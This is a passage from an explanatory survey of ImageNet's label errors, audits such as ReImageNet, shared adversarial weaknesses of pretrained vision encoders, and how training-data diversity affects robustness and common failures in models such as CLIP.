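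In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) call the shared encoder a "single point of failure". Their attacks changed pixel values by at most 3 out of 255 and cut the accuracy of a classifier built on DINOv2 from 94.9% to below 0.5%. They also attacked PaliGemma, a multimodal model with a frozen SigLIP encoder, by disturbing only the encoder's features. PaliGemma's accuracy on open questions about pictures fell from 77.1% to as low as 32.7%. SigLIP is not an ImageNet classifier, so the shared weakness here comes from reusing the same weights, whatever data they were trained on.

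The defence by Belousov and colleagues reduces each colour to a few levels, spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels and then blurs the picture slightly. With three levels, the DINOv2 classifier kept 79.6% accuracy under the strongest attack, but its accuracy on normal pictures fell to 90.8%. They report that the defence also worked against attackers who knew about the rounding. It needs no retraining, so developers can use it even if they cannot change the encoder.

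### When a product inherits the weaknesses

Weaknesses carry over most strongly when a developer freezes the inherited layers and the attacker has the same public weights. They can also carry over strongly after full fine-tuning if the new dataset is small, or if its pictures never show a cue the model learned from the original dataset in a different context.

The inherited weakness is smaller when the developer fine-tunes the whole network on thousands of pictures chosen so that the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. Attacks also transfer less well when the attacker's surrogate model started from different initial weights and was trained on different data. The chosen pictures address only the biases the developer knows about, and they may do nothing against attacks.

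A network avoids inheriting weaknesses through its starting weights only if those weights are random. It can still learn the same cues from its own data, and attacks built on other models can still fool it, but in Chin and colleagues' tests, attacks built on the ImageNet network rarely did.

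## How wrong are the labels, and what can an audit repair?

Every count of a network's errors on ImageNet, or of the errors two networks share, treats the dataset's labels as correct. If a photograph's label is wrong, two good networks can both classify it correctly and appear to share an error. ImageNet's makers estimated that 99.7% of their labels were correct. The most thorough audit of the validation set so far, from 2026, puts the figure at about 88%.

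### Audits from 2020 to 2024

The early audits differ mainly in how they chose which labels to check. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used a program to select images whose labels a trained model rated unlikely, then had crowd workers check them. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports that this found errors in more than 5.8% of the validation set. The method can miss a mistake that the model has learned, because the model will rate the wrong label as likely.

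*From ImageNet to Image Classification* reports a test in which crowd workers considered alternatives to ImageNet's labels. For nearly 40% of the images, the workers chose another label at least as often as ImageNet's, though the paper notes that the test may underestimate support for the original labels.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* used six networks to propose an average of 7.4 labels per image. Where all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it unchecked, a shortcut that would have missed any mistake all the networks had learned. Five crowd workers judged each proposal for the remaining 24,889 of the 50,000 images. The final set had at least one label for 46,837 images and none for the other 3,163. The original label was acceptable for 90% of those 46,837 images.

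A panel of experts led by Vijay Vasudevan (2022) reviewed only the 676 images that two of the best models of the time had apparently still got wrong. According to Peychev and colleagues, in 298 of these cases the model was right, the picture was ambiguous, or ImageNet's label was flawed.

These audits often contradict one another. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) found that 57.2% of the validation images had been checked by more than one team, and that the teams agreed on only a little over half of those. They disagreed mainly because many classes have no clear definition. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the class contains domestic cats, wild cats from South America and tigers. "Sunglass" was meant to be a lens for starting fires, but became a second class for sunglasses.

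Some classes need an expert to check their labels. Kisel and colleagues had one check four related animals in the validation set, and found that 68% of the "mink" labels were correct, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret" (one picture out of 50). Most of the other pictures in that last class show domestic ferrets, so repairing it would take new photographs of black-footed ferrets as well as relabelling.

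Other faults concern the selection of images rather than naming. The "canoe" class contains mostly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set. Of the 50 validation images of planetariums, 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. The validation set also contains 797 exact copies of training images, each labeled differently from the original.

### Relabelling the whole validation set

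Several of the same researchers then started again from nothing. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images and released the result as ReImageNet. They worked as follows:

1. They trained seven annotators and divided the classes into 97 groups of related ones, usually about seven to a group, so that nobody had to keep 1,000 classes in mind.
2. Before labelling a class, an annotator looked through its pictures and wrote a definition that fitted what they actually showed, renaming the class if necessary.
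3. The annotators drew a box around each object that belonged to any of the 1,000 classes and stood out at first sight. They could consult suggestions from two models.
4. The researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and compared the results.
5. In a second pass, the annotators went back over their work with the final rules and with suggestions from multimodal models.

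The rules changed during annotation. At first the annotators had to mark every visible object, but they kept finding objects a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. They also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and a face in a mirror as a face. Volkov and colleagues conclude that nobody can write adequate instructions for a dataset of this size in advance. The second pass was still under way when they published, but they expected it to change little.

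Neither people nor models were reliable alone. In an earlier trial, the team reviewed difficult images where its annotators and the multimodal model GPT-4o disagreed. The annotators accepted the model's answer, or added it to their own, about half the time, and had been right in the other cases.

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid class, matching the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
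| One valid class, but not the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several valid classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong in the second, fourth and fifth rows, which together make up about 12% of the images. More than one class is valid for 33.3% of all images. Earlier audits put that share between 11% and 22%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original instruction to label everything.

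The 12% also depends on who is judging. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with the labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?*. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. When Guo excluded images that the annotators were unsure about, the error rate was 11.1% using ReImageNet and 15.7% using the other labels.

### Have networks learned the mistakes?

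Volkov and colleagues rescored ten models on the 48,114 images with at least one valid class, accepting any valid class as correct. Seven of the models appear here.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| SigLIP 2 | Trained on captioned web pictures | 85.82% | 88.43% | +2.61 |
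| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

EVA-02's tiny gain is suspicious because the new labels include correct answers that were marked wrong under the old ones, which should have raised every model's score. EVA-02 must have lost nearly as many points as it gained, and a model can lose a point here only by predicting an original label that the annotators rejected.

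The published figures allow a minimum count of the images where a model gave the original label even though it was wrong. EVA-02 matched the original label on about 43,940 images. Under the new labels, it got 42,570 of the images with a valid original label right, so at most that many of its matches can be to valid labels. It therefore matched a wrong label on at least 1,370 images, a third of the 4,150 where the original label is wrong and another class is right. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 440 for SigLIP 2. SigLIP 2 did not learn from ImageNet's labels, so some of these matches are probably easy mistakes, such as confusing two similar snakes. Because both counts are minimums, the real difference between the models could be larger or smaller.

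The 797 duplicated images provide a second check. Their training and validation copies have different labels, so a network that had memorised the training label would repeat it and be marked wrong. Kisel and colleagues report accuracy with and without these images, which implies that EfficientNetV2 gave the validation label for about 215 of them. OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned web pictures, gave it for about 350 despite being slightly less accurate overall, so EfficientNetV2 had evidently memorised some of the training labels.

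A third piece of evidence comes from pictures with several correct labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* considers a classifier that knows every valid label for a picture and picks one at random. On pictures labelled "desktop computer", it would match the original label only 29.9% of the time, because most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two strong networks matched it 71.1% of the time, and even VGG-16, from 2014, matched it 60.0% of the time. The paper concludes that the networks exploit biases in how ImageNet's labels were produced. That may be partly right, but a network could also beat random choice by naming the most prominent object.

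Networks trained on ImageNet's labels therefore seem to have learned some of the labels' quirks. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites earlier work that also found high-capacity models prone to repeating systematic label errors. But the five or six points that multimodal models gained under the new labels are a poor measure of this effect. Those models had far more answers marked wrong under the old labels, so more of them could become correct under the new ones. They also depend on the names of the classes, which are often misleading. OpenCLIP recognised 48% of the "canoe" pictures under that name and all of them when Kisel and colleagues changed the name to "kayak". ReImageNet's annotators also saw suggestions from multimodal models, which may have biased the new labels towards such models' answers.

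### Errors in tests built on ImageNet

Many test sets for ImageNet models reuse ImageNet's images, its classes or both. ImageNet-C, for example, adds noise and blur to the validation images, so it has the same wrong labels. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet use new photographs but keep some or all of ImageNet's classes, including the badly defined ones.

Volkov and colleagues did not relabel these sets. They estimated a minimum number of errors from two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and a large SigLIP 2. When both models give the same answer for an ImageNet picture, the new labels contradict them only 2% to 5% of the time, depending on the classes. If the two are equally reliable on another test set, but its labels contradict them more often, the excess must come from wrong labels:

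minimum number of wrong labels = (e_test − e_ImageNet) × n

Here n is the number of test-set pictures on which the models agree, e_test is the share of those pictures whose label differs from the models' shared prediction, and e_ImageNet is the corresponding share for ImageNet with its corrected labels.

| Test set | Contents | e_ImageNet | e_test | Minimum wrong labels | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
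| ImageNetV2 | New photographs like ImageNet's | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons and toys | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | Objects in odd positions | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 | 2.3% |

The assumption is doubtful for most of these sets because their makers chose pictures that models find hard. Two models may well agree on a wrong answer more often for a chair lying on its side than for an ordinary ImageNet photograph. Some of the excess would then come from model errors, and the "minimum" could be too high.

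Volkov and colleagues also say that the derivative sets "inherit and amplify" ImageNet's errors, since e_test is 1.7 to 5.8 times e_ImageNet. But this compares the newer sets' uncorrected labels with ImageNet's corrected ones, so it can't show that the newer sets are worse than ImageNet was before the correction.

Guo checked two of the hardest sets more directly in November 2026. ImageNet-Hard collects images that a CLIP model failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of them come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could look them up in ReImageNet. ReImageNet's annotators had been able to decide on labels for 5,464 of these images, and for 32% of those, none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts was correct.

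ImageNet-A did better. One person tried to label 200 of its pictures without seeing any model's answers, and could decide on 140. The existing label was wrong for 10% of those, which is no worse than in ImageNet itself. People had picked out clear pictures of single objects for ImageNet-A after the ResNet-50 failed on them, which may have removed many bad labels. The error rate across all 200 pictures could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the 60 undecided ones are mislabelled, and the estimate relies on a single annotator.

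Guo also had two multimodal models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge the labels. On ImageNet images that classifiers tend to fail, the two models jointly caught 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator found. So an automated audit that works on one set of images can miss nearly all the wrong labels in another.

Correcting the labels affected scores less than these error rates suggest. When Guo counted as correct only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture, the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for correct answers that the original labels had marked wrong, but lost credit for answers that had matched incorrect labels. None of the top ten models moved more than two places in the ranking.

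### What the wrong labels do to counts of shared failure

Guo also ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels (a different 66 from those in the ImageNetV2 study) on the validation images and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of the images that ReImageNet's annotators could decide, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. About one in eight showed a single object with the correct label.

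The pattern held on ImageNetV2. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* relabelled that set, and by the new labels, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed on had been mislabelled.

Most of the images that every ImageNet network appears to get wrong are therefore poor evidence of a common weakness. Mania and colleagues' finding that 66 models all missed the same 4.7% of images should count for much less, as should the "impossible" images of Meding and colleagues, who knew of far fewer label errors. Label errors affect comparisons of two networks less, because 28% of the images that a single ResNet-50 gets wrong are mislabeled, so most of its errors are real. The tests on silhouettes and drawings by Geirhos and colleagues use only 16 broad categories, which don't require telling apart similar species such as minks and polecats.

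Some shared failures remain after the labels are corrected. Of the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified, Guo kept the 444 that show only the labelled class according to both relabellings. A separate group of 36 models, most of them trained on far larger collections, got just 44% of these right.

### Do wrong labels cause the weaknesses?

The training set also contains label errors, and these can affect what a network learns, whereas errors in the validation set only distort its scores. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training pictures labelled "tiger cat", and it classified 23.8% of them as tigers. They consider this a reliable estimate of the share of tigers in the class.

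Geirhos and colleagues tested whether label errors make networks fragile as part of their 2021 comparison of 52 models. CLIP had done unusually well on altered pictures, possibly because it had learned from better labels. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images, then trained two ResNet-50s from scratch, one on CLIP's top answer for each image and the other on its full list of probabilities. Neither network did better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on altered pictures such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy images, and neither made notably more human-like errors. The team concluded that label errors are unlikely to be what limits standard networks.

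The experiment supports only a weaker conclusion, because CLIP's labels differed from ImageNet's but were probably no cleaner. The retrained networks matched the original validation labels only 63.5% and 64.6% of the time, compared with about 76% for a normal ResNet-50. That drop is too large for corrected mistakes to explain, so CLIP must have introduced many mistakes of its own. The experiment does show that replacing one imperfect set of labels with another, on the same photographs, does not remove the fragility.

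*Are we done with ImageNet?* took the more cautious approach of removing doubtful training pictures. The team split the training set into ten parts, trained a strong model on nine of them at a time, and deleted pictures from the tenth if their labels did not match the model's predictions. This removed about 10% of the training set. The cleaning raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to 76.4% in a standard training run, and from 75.9% to 77.4% in a run ten times as long, where a network has more time to memorise bad labels. Cleaner labels evidently help a little on ordinary pictures, but the team did not test the networks on unusual ones.

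Correcting labels also can't remove a cue such as the hummingbirds' feeders, because those pictures already have the right label. Labeling every object in a picture could help with some cues. For example, training a network on pictures labeled with both "mouse" and "keyboard" could make it less likely to confuse the two. But the feeders would still be unlabeled, because they have no class of their own.

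Nobody has yet trained a network on labels that people have corrected. ReImageNet covers only the validation set, and Volkov and colleagues warn that their new definitions may not fit the training pictures. For example, if the "canoe" class were redefined to mean kayaks, the new definition would be wrong for most of its training images.

Peychev and colleagues give some reason to think that models' real errors are becoming less serious. They automatically sorted the errors of 962 models, first setting aside those explained by overlapping classes or missing labels, then confusions between similar things. The share of errors that remained fell as accuracy on the original labels rose, and at equal accuracy it was lower for models trained on more data. By this measure, accuracy on the original labels is still useful for judging a model, despite the flaws in those labels.

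### How many labels need checking?

An audit that only has to measure the error rate can check a random sample. For an error rate p and a margin of error m, the textbook formula asks for about

n = 4p(1 − p) / m²

checks at 95.5% confidence. If one label in twelve is wrong and the margin is two percentage points, that comes to about 760. The formula is an approximation, however, and it requires the auditor to guess p beforehand and to fix the sample size before starting. A stricter rule, Serfling's inequality, makes no assumption about p but needs 4,112 checks on ReImageNet.

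Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed a method that lets the auditor stop at any time, with a similarly strict guarantee. After each check, it predicts where the remaining labels are most uncertain, samples more heavily there, and corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. On ReImageNet, it reached the two-point margin after a median of 1,394 checks, compared with 1,539 when it sampled purely at random, so most of the reduction came from the better statistics rather than from choosing which labels to check.

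A few days' work can therefore show roughly how many of a dataset's labels are wrong, but not which classes have the most errors. With 1,394 checks spread over 1,000 classes, an auditor would see one or two images labeled "black-footed ferret" and might miss a class in which 98% of the labels are wrong.

An overall error rate also may not show how the errors affect results. Lin and colleagues worked mainly with Kenyan wildlife records of the kind that determine conservation payments to landowners. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after expert checking. Labelling cattle as lions can raise such a score substantially, while mistaking one common species for another barely affects it. An auditor who knows how a dataset will be used can concentrate on the errors that matter for that use, but a shared corpus has thousands of users with different purposes.

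### Beyond the labels

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that every dataset should come with written answers to standard questions about why its makers built it, what it contains, how they collected it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. A datasheet for ImageNet could have mentioned that the validation pictures were up to three years newer than the training pictures, but not the building in Buenos Aires, which presumably nobody had noticed.

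Automated tools can find some patterns that a dataset's makers overlooked. REVISE, by Angelina Wang, Arvind Narayanan and Olga Russakovsky (2020), measures which objects tend to appear together, how a dataset portrays different groups of people, and where its pictures come from. It relies largely on existing annotations, so it can reveal little about an object that nobody labelled, such as the feeder, which researchers found by searching a trained network.

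Withdrawing a dataset is the most drastic response to a bad audit, and it often fails to end the dataset's use. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology took down 80 Million Tiny Images in 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported slurs among its labels. But researchers never stopped using CIFAR-10, which is a subset of it. Guo ran experiments on CIFAR-10 in 2026, as did Lin and colleagues. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite three collections of pictures of people. Their creators had withdrawn two of these collections, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, in 2019, but researchers went on using copies and derived datasets.

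Newer datasets have the same problem. In December 2023, the organisation LAION took down LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned web pictures, after Stanford researchers found that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION released a cleaned version the next year, but this did not change models already trained on the old one.

A dataset distributed as a list of links has a further weakness, because the pictures behind the links can change. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that outsiders could exploit this to alter part of a web-hosted dataset after its makers had collected and checked it. As a defence, the makers can publish a checksum for each picture, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is edited. Users can then discard pictures that no longer match, though they will also lose pictures that a website has merely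 resized. ImageNet-1k is less exposed because it circulates as a fixed set of files. Checksums can't correct its wrong labels, however, because they only show whether a copy matches the original.

People who use a finished model can rarely check any of this, because they don't know what data it was trained on. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content, following an official template. The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. But the European Commission's guidelines reserve the term "general-purpose" for very large models that can do many different tasks, which excludes ordinary image classifiers. A company that sells a classifier built on ImageNet weights therefore has no duty under this article to mention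 ImageNet. Even for models the article covers, the summary has to describe only the main collections, and a dataset as small as ImageNet might not count as one.

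## Would more varied training data make models fail less alike?

An audit that corrects wrong labels can't supply the pictures a dataset lacks. If most of ImageNet's pictures of tench show the fish in an angler's hands, the obvious fix is to add pictures taken in other places by other photographers. The added pictures might make each model more robust, so that it loses less accuracy on unfamiliar images. They might also make different models fail on different images, so that one model could be used to detect another's mistakes.

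Models can become more robust and still fail on the same images. If every developer moved from ImageNet to the same better dataset, each model might make fewer errors but still share those errors with the others. Two developers with narrow but different datasets might build mediocre models that rarely fail on the same images.

### What makes a single model more robust

A model with higher ImageNet accuracy usually does better on similar test sets too, which makes robustness hard to measure. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore compare a model's accuracy on new images with what its ImageNet accuracy would predict:

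effective robustness = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

The function β comes from a line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, video frames and artificially damaged pictures. Most techniques designed to make models robust did little for unaltered photographs. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with resistance to noise, blur and similar damage (0.24), and hardly at all with resistance to adversarial attacks (−0.05).

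Larger and more varied training sets were the main exception, but the gains were small. One network trained with 300 million extra pictures lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, instead of the 8.6 predicted from its ImageNet accuracy. Another network trained on the same pictures gained nothing. Training on smaller portions of ImageNet, from half to one thirty-second, changed accuracy but not effective robustness, so quantity alone evidently did not cause the gains. On ImageNet-R, the test set of art, cartoons and toys, some models trained on extra data gained far more, up to 29 points.

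CLIP, which appeared the following year, did much better. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that it loses about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet models lose about 12. CLIP differs from those models in the content and number of its training images, its learning from captions, its training objective and its use of text prompts to name the classes. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences.

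For "Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)", Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one network on the pictures and text using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both had about the same effective robustness, so captions add little robustness when the pictures stay the same. Neither network came close to CLIP's effective robustness.

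The reverse experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP-style training does give robustness. The team trained a network on the pictures without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full set, and was about as robust. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training pictures.

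They did not measure diversity, though, and much of ImageNet also came from Flickr. Ali Shirali and Moritz Hardt give a more specific explanation in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023). They rebuilt ImageNet's classes by searching the captions in LAION, without looking at the pictures. The pictures within each class varied much more than ImageNet's do, and ImageNet models did markedly worse on them. ImageNet's makers had people look at every picture, which favours typical examples, while a caption search doesn't filter out unusual ones, such as a picture of an overturned chair. Some of the advantage of web collections may therefore come from less selection, not just from more sources.

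CLIP might also have seen pictures much like the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training pictures that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's pictures do. The retrained models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models. But removing the closest matches to a test set of drawings still leaves many other drawings in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed whole styles and found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on a style came from training on examples of it. More varied training data therefore seems to help most with the kinds of picture it adds.

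### Why mixing sources can dilute robustness

Different sources of pictures seem to protect models against different failures, so a mixture might be expected to protect against all of them. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and two collections from the wider web. No source was best on every test. For example, Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the most robustness on ObjectNet.

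On each test, the robustness of models trained on equal numbers of pictures from YFCC and LAION fell between that of models trained on either source alone. Neither doubling the total from 15 to 30 million pictures nor averaging the outputs of models trained separately on each source changed this.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the dilution with a simplified classifier that has to tell two classes apart. Each source teaches it a direction θ in the space of features, and each test set has its own ideal direction. If two test sets are equally noisy, accuracy on the second rises with accuracy on the first along a line (on a suitable scale) with

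slope = cos(angle between θ and second test) / cos(angle between θ and first test)

Suppose the ideal direction is 0° for photographs and 60° for sketches. A slope of 1 means the classifier is equally accurate on both. If it learns a direction of 0° from one source, the slope is 0.50, and if it learns 30° from another, the slope is 1.00. From an equal mixture of the two sources, it learns roughly the average direction, 15°, and the slope is 0.73. Adding more of the same mixture makes the classifier more accurate but does not change the direction it learns.

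A mixture does worse than the best single source for a known test, but a developer who doesn't know what pictures a product will have to handle may reasonably prefer it. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained networks without labels on each of six large collections and on an equal mixture of all six, keeping the total number of pictures fixed. On every collection, the network trained on that collection did best, but the one trained on the mixture had the best average. They measured validation loss (how badly a network does its label-free training task on new pictures), not accuracy at naming objects, so the two studies are only loosely comparable.

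### Replacing ImageNet as a starting point

Some researchers have tried to replace ImageNet for pre-training, usually because of privacy, copyright or the cost of labels. Yuki Asano and colleagues made PASS (2021), a set of about 1.4 million openly licensed pictures without people. It has no labels, so it suits only methods that learn from pictures alone. Models pre-trained on PASS with those methods performed similarly after fine-tuning to models pre-trained on ImageNet, even at locating people's limbs. PASS cannot replace ImageNet as a benchmark, and its pictures come from YFCC, a collection drawn from Flickr, so they may reflect the habits of Flickr's photographers.

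FractalDB, by Hirokatsu Kataoka and colleagues (2020), consists of computer-generated fractals instead of photographs. A program draws each fractal by repeatedly applying simple geometric transformations to a point and marking where it lands. Each set of transformations defines a class, so nobody has to label the images and the labels are always right. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on the larger version of FractalDB reached 77.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, compared with 84.6% after pre-training on ImageNet. The gap has since shrunk. In a later study, a transformer pre-trained on fractals scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.0% for ImageNet. In 2022 Kataoka and colleagues reported that a transformer pre-trained on generated shapes reached 82.7% on ImageNet-1k after fine-tuning, compared with 81.8% for one pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

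Realistic synthetic pictures reduce dependence on ImageNet less than they seem to. Shekoofeh Azizi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the image generator Imagen on ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on its output. The ResNet-50 classified 69.2% of ImageNet's real pictures correctly, compared with about 76% after standard training on the real photographs. Because the generator had learned from ImageNet what each class looks like, it could easily reproduce the dataset's patterns, such as hummingbirds appearing at feeders.

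Fractals have the least in common with ImageNet, since a network can't learn about feeders from them. But it can still learn about feeders during fine-tuning. And if many developers downloaded the same fractal-trained weights, an attacker could download them too.

### Can a network tell which dataset a picture came from?

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested for dataset bias by training a simple classifier to name which of twelve datasets a picture came from. If all twelve had been fair samples of the visual world, the classifier could only have guessed and would have been right 8% of the time, but it was right 39% of the time. They also found that a model trained to recognise cars in one dataset did much worse on cars in another.

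Liu and He repeated the game with collections meant to be large and varied. Three of these were YFCC, Conceptual Captions (from assorted web pages) and DataComp, which comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After training on a million pictures from each, a network correctly named the source of 84.7% of new pictures. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, where guessing would give 33.3%. When the team split a single collection into three at random, networks did no better than chance on new pictures, so the network's success with the three collections reflects real differences between them.

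| Collections to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| YFCC, CC, ImageNet | 92.7% |
| YFCC, CC, DataComp | 84.7% |
| YFCC, DataComp, LAION | 72.1% |
| DataComp, LAION, ImageNet | 68.2% |
| CC, DataComp, LAION | 62.8% |

A network trained to identify which of three datasets a picture came from is least accurate on the four trios, out of 20 possible, that contain both DataComp and LAION. Always recognising the third dataset and guessing between those two would score 67%, so the network can barely tell them apart. Both datasets come from Common Crawl, and the makers of both filtered their pictures with CLIP. Developers who train on one rather than the other may therefore be using very similar data.

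The high scores elsewhere may exaggerate the differences in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noticed that the collections' original pictures differ in size, and that shrinking them to a standard size leaves faint traces. They fed meaningless generated textures to networks trained to identify which collection a picture came from. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of textures 100 pixels wide to DataComp, which has many small pictures. Networks trained only on the resizing traces, with the picture subtracted, scored 88% to 89%, better than those trained on the pictures.

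To compare content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou took features from DINOv2, a model that learns to ignore changes of scale, and had a program sort the pictures into three groups without using their sources. The groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time. The researchers conclude that the collections differ little in content.

Their experiments do undermine the 84.7% as a measure of bias. But a sorting program groups pictures by their largest differences, such as animals versus products, so it could miss a smaller, consistent difference between two collections. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple classifier on the same frozen DINOv2 features, it identified the source 67% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from traces of resizing, so the difference in content probably lies between the sorting program's figure and 67%.

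If separate web datasets have similar content, models trained on them are less likely to fail in different ways. Even large differences in content would not guarantee different failures, because two datasets can contain different shares of wedding photographs and still show polar bears in the same settings.

### Misleading cues in web-trained models

CLIP also relies on misleading cues, such as the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that on the Waterbirds dataset, which pastes birds onto new backgrounds, CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds over water but only 70.1% of the same birds over land.

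Most tests for such cues started from the failures of ImageNet models, so they may make CLIP look more robust than it is. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test built from CLIP's failures. It has photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife. According to *SwordBench* (2026), one part of the test shows each animal against a common background and the other against an uncommon one, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models did much worse on the uncommon backgrounds, whatever their design and training data, while the same backgrounds had little effect on ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues also found that larger models and better training data reduced the problem.

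The comparison with ImageNet models is unfair in the same way as one that uses ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) object that the pictures were divided into easy and hard by CLIP's accuracy, so CLIP was bound to show a gap. They also doubt that backgrounds explain the gap. One CLIP model got 32.1% of the easy pictures wrong and 46.6% of the hard ones. The researchers hid different regions of each picture to see which had led to the answer, and attributed only about 7% of the errors in either group to the background. At that rate, backgrounds account for about one point of the 14.5-point gap. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

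That count may be too low. A model that labels a polar bear on grass as a brown bear may be looking at the bear, but snow in the background would have settled which kind it was. Agarwal and colleagues themselves found a much larger effect when they used an image editor to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 new settings each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing to more than 50 points depending on the class. Flaws in the editing could account for some of the drop.

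*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that for two large CLIP models, isolating the animal from its background left the CounterAnimal gap almost unchanged, at about 10 and 6 points. For those models, the hard part of CounterAnimal must contain pictures in which the animals themselves are harder to recognize. Volkov and colleagues also list CounterAnimal among the test sets that inherit badly defined classes from ImageNet. It shows that web-trained models share weaknesses, but it is a poor measure of how much backgrounds contribute to them.

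Training on web data may also replace some weaknesses with others. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on misleading cues, including 50 from Neuhaus and colleagues' work on ImageNet. CLIP resisted them better than ordinary feature-based classifiers, but it was significantly worse with ambiguous class names ("crane" can be a bird or a machine) and with written words in the picture. Captions often repeat the words in a picture, so reading those words helps during CLIP's training but not during ImageNet training.

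### CLIP and LAION as the new common dependence

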